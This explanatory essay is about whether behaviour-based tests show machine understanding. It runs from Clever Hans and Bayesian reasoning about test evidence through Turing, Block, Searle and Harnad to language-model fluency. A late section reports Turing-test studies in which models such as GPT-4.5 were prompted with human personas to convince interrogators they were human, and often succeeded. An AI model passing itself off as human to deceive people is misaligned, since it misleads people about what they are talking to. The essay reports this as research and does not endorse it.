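# Behaviour-based tests of machine understanding: why fluent output and task success can diverge from competence

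## What is a behaviour-based test of understanding, and what can a pass or a failure tell us?

A behaviour-based test of understanding infers an ability from what a system says or does, without inspecting how the system works inside. School exams and driving tests are examples, as are most benchmarks (the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score artificial intelligence systems). The inference can be wrong, because behaviour that people read as a sign of an ability can have another cause. One of the best-documented early cases involved a horse in Berlin.

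### Clever Hans

In 1904, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten exhibited his horse Hans for free. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He also gave the factors of 28, named musical notes, and spelled words using a table that assigned each letter a pair of numbers. Experienced educators judged him to be at the level of a 13- or 14-year-old child. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a trick. In September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched von Osten closely and found no signals.

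The psychologist Carl Stumpf then led a longer investigation in October and November, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes how he first varied what the questioner knew. When he showed Hans numeral cards that nobody else present could see, Hans read 8% of 49 correctly. When the questioner knew the number, he read 98% of 42 correctly. For addition, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans was right 3 times in 31, but 29 times in 31 when the experimenters repeated the problems knowing the answers.

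Von Osten explained such failures by saying that the horse sensed the questioner's ignorance and lost respect for him. A second control addressed this objection by using a questioner who knew the answer and fitting Hans with large blinders. Hans got 6% right in the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% in the 56 where he could see him despite the blinders. So neither the questioner's ignorance nor the discomfort of the blinders explains the failures. An earlier, smaller pair of blinders had left 39 of 108 trials in which nobody could say whether Hans had peered round the edge. Anyone who counted those trials as "unseen" would have concluded that he did not need to see the questioner.

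Hans was watching for movements of the questioner's head. After posing a problem, the questioner leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were making these movements. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making them deliberately. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

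Pfungst concluded that Hans perceived slight movements far better than the average man does, and could keep his attention on them. Hans responded accurately to the head signal from up to three and a half metres away. The exhibitions thoroughly tested this ability, though the audience believed they were testing his arithmetic.

### Competence, performance and what a test measures

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. Competence is an underlying ability that holds across the situations where it should apply. Performance is what a system does on a particular occasion, under that occasion's conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday". She knows the past tense of "swim", so the slip is a fault of performance. An English speaker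 who knows no Mandarin and fails to follow a Mandarin sentence lacks the knowledge itself. Firestone wants researchers to ask, whenever a machine and a person behave differently, whether the difference is one of competence or performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A written driving test, for example, measures knowledge of the rules of the road quite well but hardly measures skill at parking. Psychologists developed the idea for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) argues that benchmarks of abstract abilities like "reasoning" need it for the same reason. Lin (2027) stresses in *From Prompts to Constructs* that validity is a property of a particular interpretation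 of the scores, not of the test itself. Hans's taps, for instance, were excellent evidence that he had sharp eyes but poor evidence that he could do arithmetic. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly present a benchmark result as if it were the capability.

Four more terms describe how a test can mislead and how a tester can find out.

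A shortcut is a pattern in the training or test material that lets a person, animal or machine get right answers without the ability being tested. For example, a pupil might notice that the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually correct. Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic, relied on his questioner's head movements.

A nuisance change alters a test item in a way that should not affect the correct response. If a word problem about apples becomes one about pears, a competent pupil should still give the same answer. How long Pfungst stayed bent over was irrelevant to the sum of 3 and 4, yet changing it doubled Hans's answer. Language models have comparable weaknesses. Lin describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. Lin also cites studies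 in which extra spaces, altered punctuation or a new order of examples changed accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

A counterfactual change, by contrast, should alter the correct response. For example, a parent asks a child for the red cup, then asks for the blue one with the same cups on the table. A child who brings the red cup again may have been following habit or the parent's gaze. Hans failed this sort of test whenever his questioner didn't know the answer. In one series he tapped 9 for a card showing 7 and again for a card showing 3.

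A blind baseline is the score a system gets when the tester withholds essential information from it. If someone can correctly answer most of the questions in a quiz on a novel they haven't opened, the quiz does not require reading the novel. Pfungst ran an equivalent test when he left out the question, without even thinking it to himself, and Hans answered just as well.

### Two errors

A tester can credit a system with an ability it lacks, as Hans's admirers did, or miss an ability it has. Both errors occur because performance depends on more than the competence being tested. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that these irrelevant factors are hard to detect because they can either help or hinder performance.

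Firestone's example of a missed ability is infants' knowledge that unsupported objects fall. Babies drop their favourite toys, but this may only show poor motor control. When psychologists used a puppet show instead and measured how long infants looked, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle does not always reveal an ability, though. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. His failure is better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak, because signing does not depend on the vocal tract.

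The standard of comparison can also bias a test. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring animals or machines against an inflated view of human ability. A system may then fail a test that many people would also fail.

Pfungst guarded against both errors by alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. Otherwise, the low scores would have been much weaker evidence, because the horse might have been tired or uncooperative.

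### How much a pass is worth

Probability theory gives the inference an exact form. Let the odds of an ability be the probability that a system has it divided by the probability that it does not. After a pass,

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | ability) / P(pass | no ability)

The prior odds describe what it was reasonable to believe before the test, and the posterior odds describe what it is reasonable to believe after it. P(pass | ability) is the probability that a system with the ability passes, and P(pass | no ability) is the probability that a system without it passes. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which *Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes as the force with which an observation moves belief. For a failure, the same formula applies with the probabilities of failing in place of the probabilities of passing.

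Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having some ability. On an easy test, 95% of systems with the ability pass, and so do 80% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so a pass raises the probability that the system has the ability to only about 54%. On a stricter test, the pass rates are 90% and 5%. The likelihood ratio is 18, and a pass raises the probability to about 95%. A pass on the easy test is very weak evidence of the ability, even though systems with the ability pass it more often than the stricter one. This difference in evidence comes almost entirely from how often systems without the ability pass each test.

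The table also includes a third case, a test so awkward that only 30% of able systems pass it. All the figures are invented, and each row starts from a probability of 0.50.

| Test | P(pass given ability) | P(pass given no ability) | Probability of ability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Awkward | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

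The easy test is more informative when a system fails it than when it passes. On the awkward test, a pass is fairly strong evidence of competence, but a failure is very weak evidence against it, since most competent systems fail too. A pass and a failure on the same test can therefore deserve quite different weights, so no single rating can describe how good a test is.

When the questioner knew which numeral was shown, Hans identified 98% of them correctly, although he could not read. A horse that could read would have done no better, so the likelihood ratio of a correct answer was about 1, and thousands of spectators could watch for months without learning whether he could do arithmetic. When the questioner did not know the numeral, Hans's rate fell to 8%. If a horse that could read had still scored 98% under those conditions, each correct answer would have had a likelihood ratio of about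 12.

The conclusion to draw from a pass also depends on the prior odds. Someone who thought a horse had a one in a thousand chance of being able to add should still put that chance below 2% after it passes the strict test once. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) makes this dependence explicit and connects the likelihood ratio with the work of the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In her account, a hypothesis has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have exposed an error had there been one.

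Repeating a weak test can make up for its weakness if the passes are independent, but they seldom are. The ratios of independent passes multiply, so about seventeen passes on the easy test would equal one on the strict test. *Phantom Evidence* shows that successes which share a shortcut are correlated, so the evidence they provide levels off as they accumulate. If a system used a shortcut to pass the first easy test, it will probably pass the next sixteen the same way.

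P(pass | no ability) is therefore the number to estimate, and the direct way to do so is to run the test on systems known to lack the ability. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does this for a benchmark of inference from evidence. In one task, a model sees an output revealed piece by piece and must judge which of eight candidate inputs produced it. The correct degree of uncertainty can be calculated at each step, which gives the benchmark an exact standard. A program built to ignore the evidence drifted away from this standard as more evidence came in. A second program, which greedily matched surface patterns, got closer but never reached it. The second program is the more useful check, because a program that guesses will fail almost any test. The doubtful cases are systems that lack the ability but have picked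 up something that correlates with it.

Everyday experience is a poor guide to this number because it comes from judging people. People are quite good at judging one another, and Mercier (2026) found that participants accurately predicted another person's performance at arithmetic. But the blog post *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that inferring general competence from performance works for humans and cannot carry over to machines. The formula suggests that this is because the denominator is small for people, since few who know no chemistry can write a good answer to an unseen chemistry question. A machine may have ways of reaching the answer that no human candidate has, so its denominator has to be measured separately.

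### A working definition of understanding

For empirical purposes, a system understands a concept, an instruction or an environment if the system uses it correctly across the varied situations it covers. Understanding in this sense is a competence and comes in degrees. A child who can add apples but not pears understands addition less well than one who can add both, and a tester can detect the difference by asking about both fruits. A single impressive answer is little evidence of understanding because it shows correct use in only one situation.

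Some philosophers require more than this, such as a grasp of what the words are about, or conscious experience. Firestone separates the question of whether a machine is "minded" in some deeper sense from the comparison of abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a sceptical case about whether language models understand linguistic content, along with the replies to it. Whether any behaviour could be enough is disputed. That dispute doesn't affect the verdict on Hans, who failed even the modest standard because he could not add when nobody in sight knew the answer.

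## Could a machine behave exactly as if it understood and still not understand?

Clever Hans failed when Pfungst controlled who knew the answer. A machine that never failed, no matter who asked the questions or what they asked, would be a much harder case. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about whether such a machine would have to understand what it was saying.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" He thought that using ordinary usage to settle the meaning of "think" would amount to holding an opinion poll.

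Turing's substitute is a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. Most discussion since has used a simpler version, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

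Typing hides the machine's looks and voice but lets the interrogator raise any subject, from chess to poetry. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes. He treated success as sufficient for his purposes but not necessary, since a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose the game.

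Turing also answered an objection based on consciousness. In a 1949 lecture, Professor Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this demand means nobody can be sure a machine thinks without being that machine. By the same standard, he said, we couldn't be sure that other people think, but in practice we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

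Turing noted that examiners already use something like his game in oral examinations, where they ask follow-up questions to find out whether a candidate understands the answers or has learnt them by rote. He imagined a machine defending a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks why not a spring day, and the machine answers that the line wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner mentions Christmas, the machine says that "a winter's day" means a typical one. These follow-ups are counterfactual changes, because each calls for a different answer. If a machine could keep up such answers, Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss them as an "easy contrivance" like a recording switched on at the right moment.

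### Block's lookup machine

Suppose, though, that the recording covered every question. The philosopher Ned Block used such a machine in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to argue that no behaviour, actual or possible, is enough for intelligence. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

Block first strengthened the view he meant to attack. If intelligence is passing the test, then the test can never be wrong, which is absurd. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass allows for lucky passes and unlucky failures, but still relies on a judge, who may be easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and let the behaviourist assume some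 acceptable definition of a "sensible" reply. Finally, he replaced "disposition" with "capacity", because a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, is still intelligent. The resulting definition of conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Now consider every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The number is vast but finite. Block imagines programmers listing all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine uses the list as follows:

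1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. It carries on in the same way until the hour is up.

This machine has the capacity the definition requires, even for questions nobody will ever ask it, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. A two-way radio also gives sensible replies, but only because a person at the other end hears the questions. Block's programmers finished their work before the conversation began, so the machine itself has the capacity to reply, although the cleverness came from the programmers.

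Block objects that searching a list is far too simple a process to be thinking, though he admits that he cannot say how rich the processing would have to be. His objection doesn't depend on people having designed the machine, which he says in a footnote would be just as stupid if its tapes had come into existence by cosmic accident. He accepts that a machine could be intelligent in its own right if it had general methods of learning and solving problems. He also doesn't require a machine to work as we do, since he would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology were very different from ours.

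Anyone who defines understanding as correct use across situations must either say that this machine understands conversation or add a condition about how it works. Block argues that our ordinary concept of intelligence already includes such a condition. In his example, a man appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves to the other. Once we learn his method, we stop crediting him with the brilliance. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, the machine example would give no reason to examine how a system works inside.

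### Could the table exist?

The obvious reply is that nobody could build this machine. Suppose the judge types 1,000 keystrokes, using 26 letters and a space. The number of possible strings is

27^1000 = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 27) ≈ 10^1431

Most of these strings are gibberish. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so about 2^1000, or 10^301, of them would read like ordinary English. According to current physics, the accessible universe can hold about 10^120 bits. Even at one bit per string, it could store only one in 10^181 of the strings that read like English.

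Block himself estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 strings, but he did not think this weakened his argument. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. He also considered an amended definition, under which the capacity counts as intelligence only if the system avoids an explosion of search. He pointed out that anyone who adopts this amendment has accepted that inner processing matters.

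In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle but argues, on statistical and physical grounds, that passing the test can give very strong evidence about a machine's inner processing.

The statistical part gets from a sample of conversations to a general capacity. Say that a machine has the capacity if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. A judge samples k of them at random, and the machine does well in more than three-quarters. If it lacks the capacity, the probability of so good a result is below e^(−k/16). For 100 conversations that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 about 1 in 10^27. (For 300, Shieber gives 1 in 10^10, but his formula yields about 1 in 140 million.)

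The physical part of the argument rules out storing the responses in a table. A table that covers any fixed share of the possible conversations must grow exponentially with their length, so a machine with S bits of storage runs out of space once the judge's remarks contain more than about log₂ S bits. Shieber generously assumes that the universe could store 10^200 bits, which limits the remarks to some 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk. For a machine that stores 10^13 bits, a little over a terabyte, the limit is about 43 characters, which a single longish question would exceed.

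The statistical part is the weaker of the two, because judges do not choose questions at random. Shieber expects a judge who chooses her own questions to do better than random sampling, since she can follow up a suspicious answer. But she may also keep to subjects that the machine handles well, and then the result is little evidence of how it handles others. He compares this to a "cooked demo", and notes that someone who only reads the transcript cannot tell whether it happened. The machine must also have no outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that needs almost no storage and could pass two tests at once by relaying each judge's messages to the other.

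Shieber defends behaviour as evidence of intelligence but not as a definition of it, since he agrees that a machine could conceivably pass without intelligence. In terms of the likelihood ratio, P(pass | no ability) is close to zero for any lookup table that could physically exist, so passing a long, free and isolated test rules such tables out. Block mentions a more practical cheat, which would combine a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's and aim only to do as well as a bored, distracted human. Shieber's calculation covers only memorised conversations, so it doesn't estimate how often such a machine would pass. He also says that some other argument against the test might succeed.

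### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle set out to refute "strong AI", the view that a computer running the right program literally understands. His argument doesn't depend on how large or crude the program is. He was responding to software from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although the story doesn't say so.

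Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches contain background knowledge, a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he returns are answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories. From outside, his answers in the two languages look equally good, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program made of these rules, Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

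The systems reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer is not decisive because it assumes that if anything inside the man understood Chinese, the man would too, which defenders of the systems reply deny. Block reports that William Lycan objected to one of Block's own examples by imagining a person shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside someone's brain. That person would see only molecules bouncing about and might wrongly conclude that nobody there was having an experience. Searle is right, though, that the systems reply offers little evidence of understanding beyond the good answers,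 and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. Searle's thought experiment shows that a person can carry out a program without understanding what it is about, but whether the larger system understands remains open.

According to the robot reply, a computer could understand if it were placed in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, because its symbols would then be connected to the things they stand for. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that symbol manipulation isn't sufficient for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the limbs, but he knows neither fact and has gained only more symbols.

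Critics combine the replies and imagine a robot that has a simulated human brain and whose behaviour matches a person's. Searle concedes that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit this robot with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would stop doing so if he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. Searle accepts behaviour as evidence, but thinks knowledge of the mechanism can override it. He also allows that something other than a brain could understand, because another material might have the brain's causal powers, just as photosynthesis might be possible with a different chemistry. However, he gives no test for telling which materials have these powers.

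### Does understanding need a body?

Stevan Harnad (1991), in *Other bodies, Other minds*, accepts Searle's argument against the typed test but thinks a body makes a difference. His Total Turing Test requires a machine to match everything people can do with language and in the physical world. A machine that talks about apples would also have to pick one out of a bowl, so its symbols would be grounded in an ability to find the objects they refer to.

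Harnad considers this test immune to Searle's argument, even though Searle had already imagined himself inside a robot. They disagree about whether perception is just more symbol manipulation. Inside the robot, Searle receives symbols that the camera has already produced. Turning light into a signal is a physical process that nobody can carry out by following rules for matching shapes, so Searle isn't doing everything the robot does. He could answer that a camera doesn't understand anything either.

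*Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?* places the test in a hierarchy:

| Level | What the machine must match |
|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human performance, as in a toy model |
| T2 | Everything people can do with symbols, tested by correspondence |
| T3 | T2, plus everything people can do in the physical world |
| T4 | T3, plus the internal workings, down to neurons and molecules |

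On this account, T2 is too weak a test, and T4 may be too strict because nobody knows which facts about neurons matter. T3 is the standard people use on one another. Harnad adds that no test at any level can guarantee that a machine has a mind.

Block's argument extends to robots. If a robot's sensors deliver a finite number of distinguishable signals, programmers could in principle build a table listing a response to every sequence of signals. This table would be even less feasible than the one for conversation, because a single picture of 100 by 100 black or white dots has about 10^3010 possible versions.

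*Peeking Behind the Screen* disputes the need for a physical test. It argues that passing a rigorous typed test already requires a life and a body like ours, because a judge can ask questions that only such a life would prepare anyone to answer. It considers even the typed test too hard to be useful. Experiments with robots can show how closely skill with words is related to skill at acting in the world.

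### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a related argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict one islander's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It manages small talk well, but then the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what the words refer to.

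Bender and Koller distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

The bear is a vivid but inessential part of the story. The octopus fails partly because the islanders never discussed bears, whereas a model trained on a large library has material on fighting them off. If that model gave excellent advice, Bender and Koller could still say that it didn't know what a stick was, and better answers alone could not refute that claim.

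Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to arguments of this kind in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They hold that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Most people who know what a dowry is have never seen one. They know how it relates to marriage, property and families, and text contains a great deal about such relations. The reply is less convincing for a request to pass *that* stick, where the listener has to connect the word to a particular object.

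### What would each side accept as evidence?

These writers disagree mostly about what, besides good behaviour, should count, and about which discovery should change our minds.

| Position | Evidence for understanding | What would undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | Good answers under long, free questioning | A simple trick, such as a recording |
| Block | Sensible behaviour produced by sufficiently rich processing | Finding that the machine looks up its replies |
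| Shieber | Success in many varied tests, too long for any stored table | Prepared questions or hidden human help |
| Searle | Human-like behaviour from an unknown mechanism, or causal powers like a brain's | Finding that a formal program explains the behaviour |
| Harnad | Human-level performance with words and objects | Inability to pick out what its words refer to |
| Bender and Koller | Learning that connects words to things or purposes outside the text | Training on form alone |
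| Piantadosi and Hill | Internal states related to one another much as human concepts are | Internal states without those relations |

Searle would not need a language model's test results to judge whether it understands, because he already knows that it runs a program. Shieber would keep asking it questions. Block, and Piantadosi and Hill, would also want to know what happens inside the model between the question and the answer.

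## What does it show when a machine's writing passes for a person's?

Fluent talk is usually a good sign that a person knows the subject. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) warn against drawing the same conclusion about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn to write by predicting text, and that training produces fluency more directly than anything else.

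### What next-word prediction rewards

In the first stage of its training, a language model reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which can be pieces of words.) The training program compares this prediction with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the model to make that word more probable. The usual penalty for each word is

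penalty = −log₂ (probability given to the actual next word)

A model that gave the word a probability of 1/2 gets a penalty of 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/8 gets 3 bits. Training reduces the total penalty over an enormous amount of text.

Almost every sentence in a language model's training text tests grammar. After "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet", for example, a model predicts the text better if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Very few sentences test long multiplication. Suppose that a million words of text contain 50,000 verbs that must agree with their subjects and 50 products of large numbers (both figures are invented). Raising the probability of each correct verb form from 50% to 99% lowers the total training loss by about 49,000 bits. Learning to multiply, which raises the probability of each correct product from 1 in 100,000 to 99%, lowers it by only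 about 830 bits. Learning grammatical agreement therefore reduces the loss about sixty times as much, although few people would call it the more impressive skill.

Training a model to predict the next word also rewards other abilities that help with prediction. For example, completing "The capital of France is" requires factual knowledge. Mahowald and colleagues accept that people put so much of what they know into words that a model trained only on text could, in principle, learn a great deal about the world. But the model is penalised for failing to predict what the writer wrote, whether or not it was true, and writers seldom state what everybody knows.

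### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues define formal linguistic competence as knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. It includes knowing that English allows "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think.

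People can lose one of these abilities and keep the other. Some patients with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and do arithmetic. People with semantic dementia can go on speaking while losing the knowledge that pumpkins are usually orange. Language models have shown a similar gap with sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". They recognised the pattern as good English but, when told that the syntax is better, had trouble inferring that the semantics is better too.

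Fluency also comes earlier in training than some other abilities. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested copies of the model OLMo 2 saved at different stages. Within 25 billion tokens, the model scored above 80% on BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. It needed at least 300 billion tokens to score reliably above chance on stories about false beliefs, such as one in which a character doesn't know that somebody has moved an object. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) followed a model that began producing well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens, with no matching jump in mathematics or common sense.

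Language models also have gaps in formal competence. According to *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), Llama-3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6% on one of BLiMP's grammar tests, no better than guessing. A far smaller model scored 78.9% after training on 100 million tokens with a small, targeted change to the text.

Mahowald and colleagues took many of their now-dated examples of functional failure from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which were poor at arithmetic with large numbers. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, write that intensive training after the prediction stage has markedly improved reasoning, although functional competence remains harder to instil than formal competence. They also searched five models for the small internal circuits responsible for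 ten tasks. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks or with one another. However, a circuit for one formal task did better at other formal tasks than at functional ones. The models therefore have no single language module, but they may partly separate formal from functional processing.

A model that reasons badly may write as smoothly as one that reasons well, so a fluent paragraph is almost no evidence of good reasoning, even if models' reasoning improves. *RogueAI* (2026) argues that this is why researchers are unimpressed when models pass the Turing test, since fluent, appropriate text is no longer rare enough to be a sign of a mind at work.

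### Three rounds of the Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran the test on a public website. Players chatted by text for up to five minutes with one unseen partner, then judged whether it was a person or a machine. The machines included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with many different sets of instructions, and ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. Over 4,730 games, players judged real people to be human 66% of the time and ELIZA 22%. GPT-4's rate ranged from 6% to 49.7% depending on its instructions, though the lowest figure comes from only 18 games.

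The test included ELIZA, a weak program, to check whether players were paying attention. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises a much larger public game in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and guessed right in 60% of their games against bots. That game had no weak program for comparison, so nobody can tell how many of the errors came from good imitation and how many from careless players.

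The website had complications too, because players chose to take part and could come back for more games, and the software favoured machines that had been doing well. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, removed these complications by assigning 500 paid participants at random to five groups. One group played the human witnesses, and each member of the other groups questioned one witness for five minutes. The questioners judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

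Participants judged GPT-4 to be human at a rate not significantly different from 50%, which Jones and Bergen had set as the mark for a pass. But the paper's title is a little too strong, because participants judged real people to be human significantly more often. They were right 67% of the time about people and 46% of the time about GPT-4, so given equal numbers of each, they would have been right 56.5% of the time, slightly better than chance.

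Jones and Bergen (2026) later ran a stricter version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was the person. The machine wins when it is picked, so random guessing would give it a 50% win rate on average. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

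OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B each took the test with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included background information such as recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

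| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat real people in both groups. LLaMA beat them among the Prolific participants and roughly matched them among the students. With the plain prompt, both models did worse than real people in both groups, but the difference was statistically significant only among the students.

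### The same model with a different verdict

Across both groups, GPT-4.5's win rate was 36% without the persona and 73% with it. Jones and Bergen assigned the machines at random, so the persona instructions very probably caused the difference. The instructions didn't change the model itself. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge of history and skill at algebra with either prompt, so the difference in verdicts can't have been a measure of those.

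GPT-4.5's low score with the plain prompt was a fault of performance, since the model could already write in the winning style. Anyone who had tested only that prompt, with students, would have concluded that GPT-4.5 couldn't pass for a person. The researchers contributed to the pass by trying five prompts on seven models beforehand and keeping the best. The plain prompt stated the goal, but the models did not work out how to reach it. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human-like but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

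Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a model with no prompt would fail trivially by saying that it is an AI. This is a good answer to anyone who denies that the models passed. Their argument that a machine can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person it is up against, is less convincing. If most interrogators pick whichever witness uses more slang, a machine that uses slang will beat a person who doesn't, however little else it can do. Jones and Bergen also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

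A win rate of 73% is also not the same thing as being indistinguishable. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, measures how well a judge tells two systems apart with the formula

advantage = |2 × accuracy − 1|

This measure is 0 for an interrogator who guesses and 1 for one who is always right or always wrong. Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with the persona were right 27% of the time, an advantage of 0.46. With the plain prompt they were right 64% of the time, an advantage of 0.28. By this measure, the persona made GPT-4.5 easier to tell from a person, although interrogators usually mistook it for the person. LLaMA with the persona was the hardest to tell from a person, at 0.12.

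### What the judges went by

Interrogators paid most attention to how their conversation partners expressed themselves. Of the reasons they gave in 2023, 35% concerned linguistic style, such as spelling and tone, and 27% concerned socio-emotional traits, such as humour. In the randomised test of 2024, 43% of the reasons concerned linguistic style, 24% socio-emotional traits, and 10% knowledge and reasoning. In the three-party test, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%.

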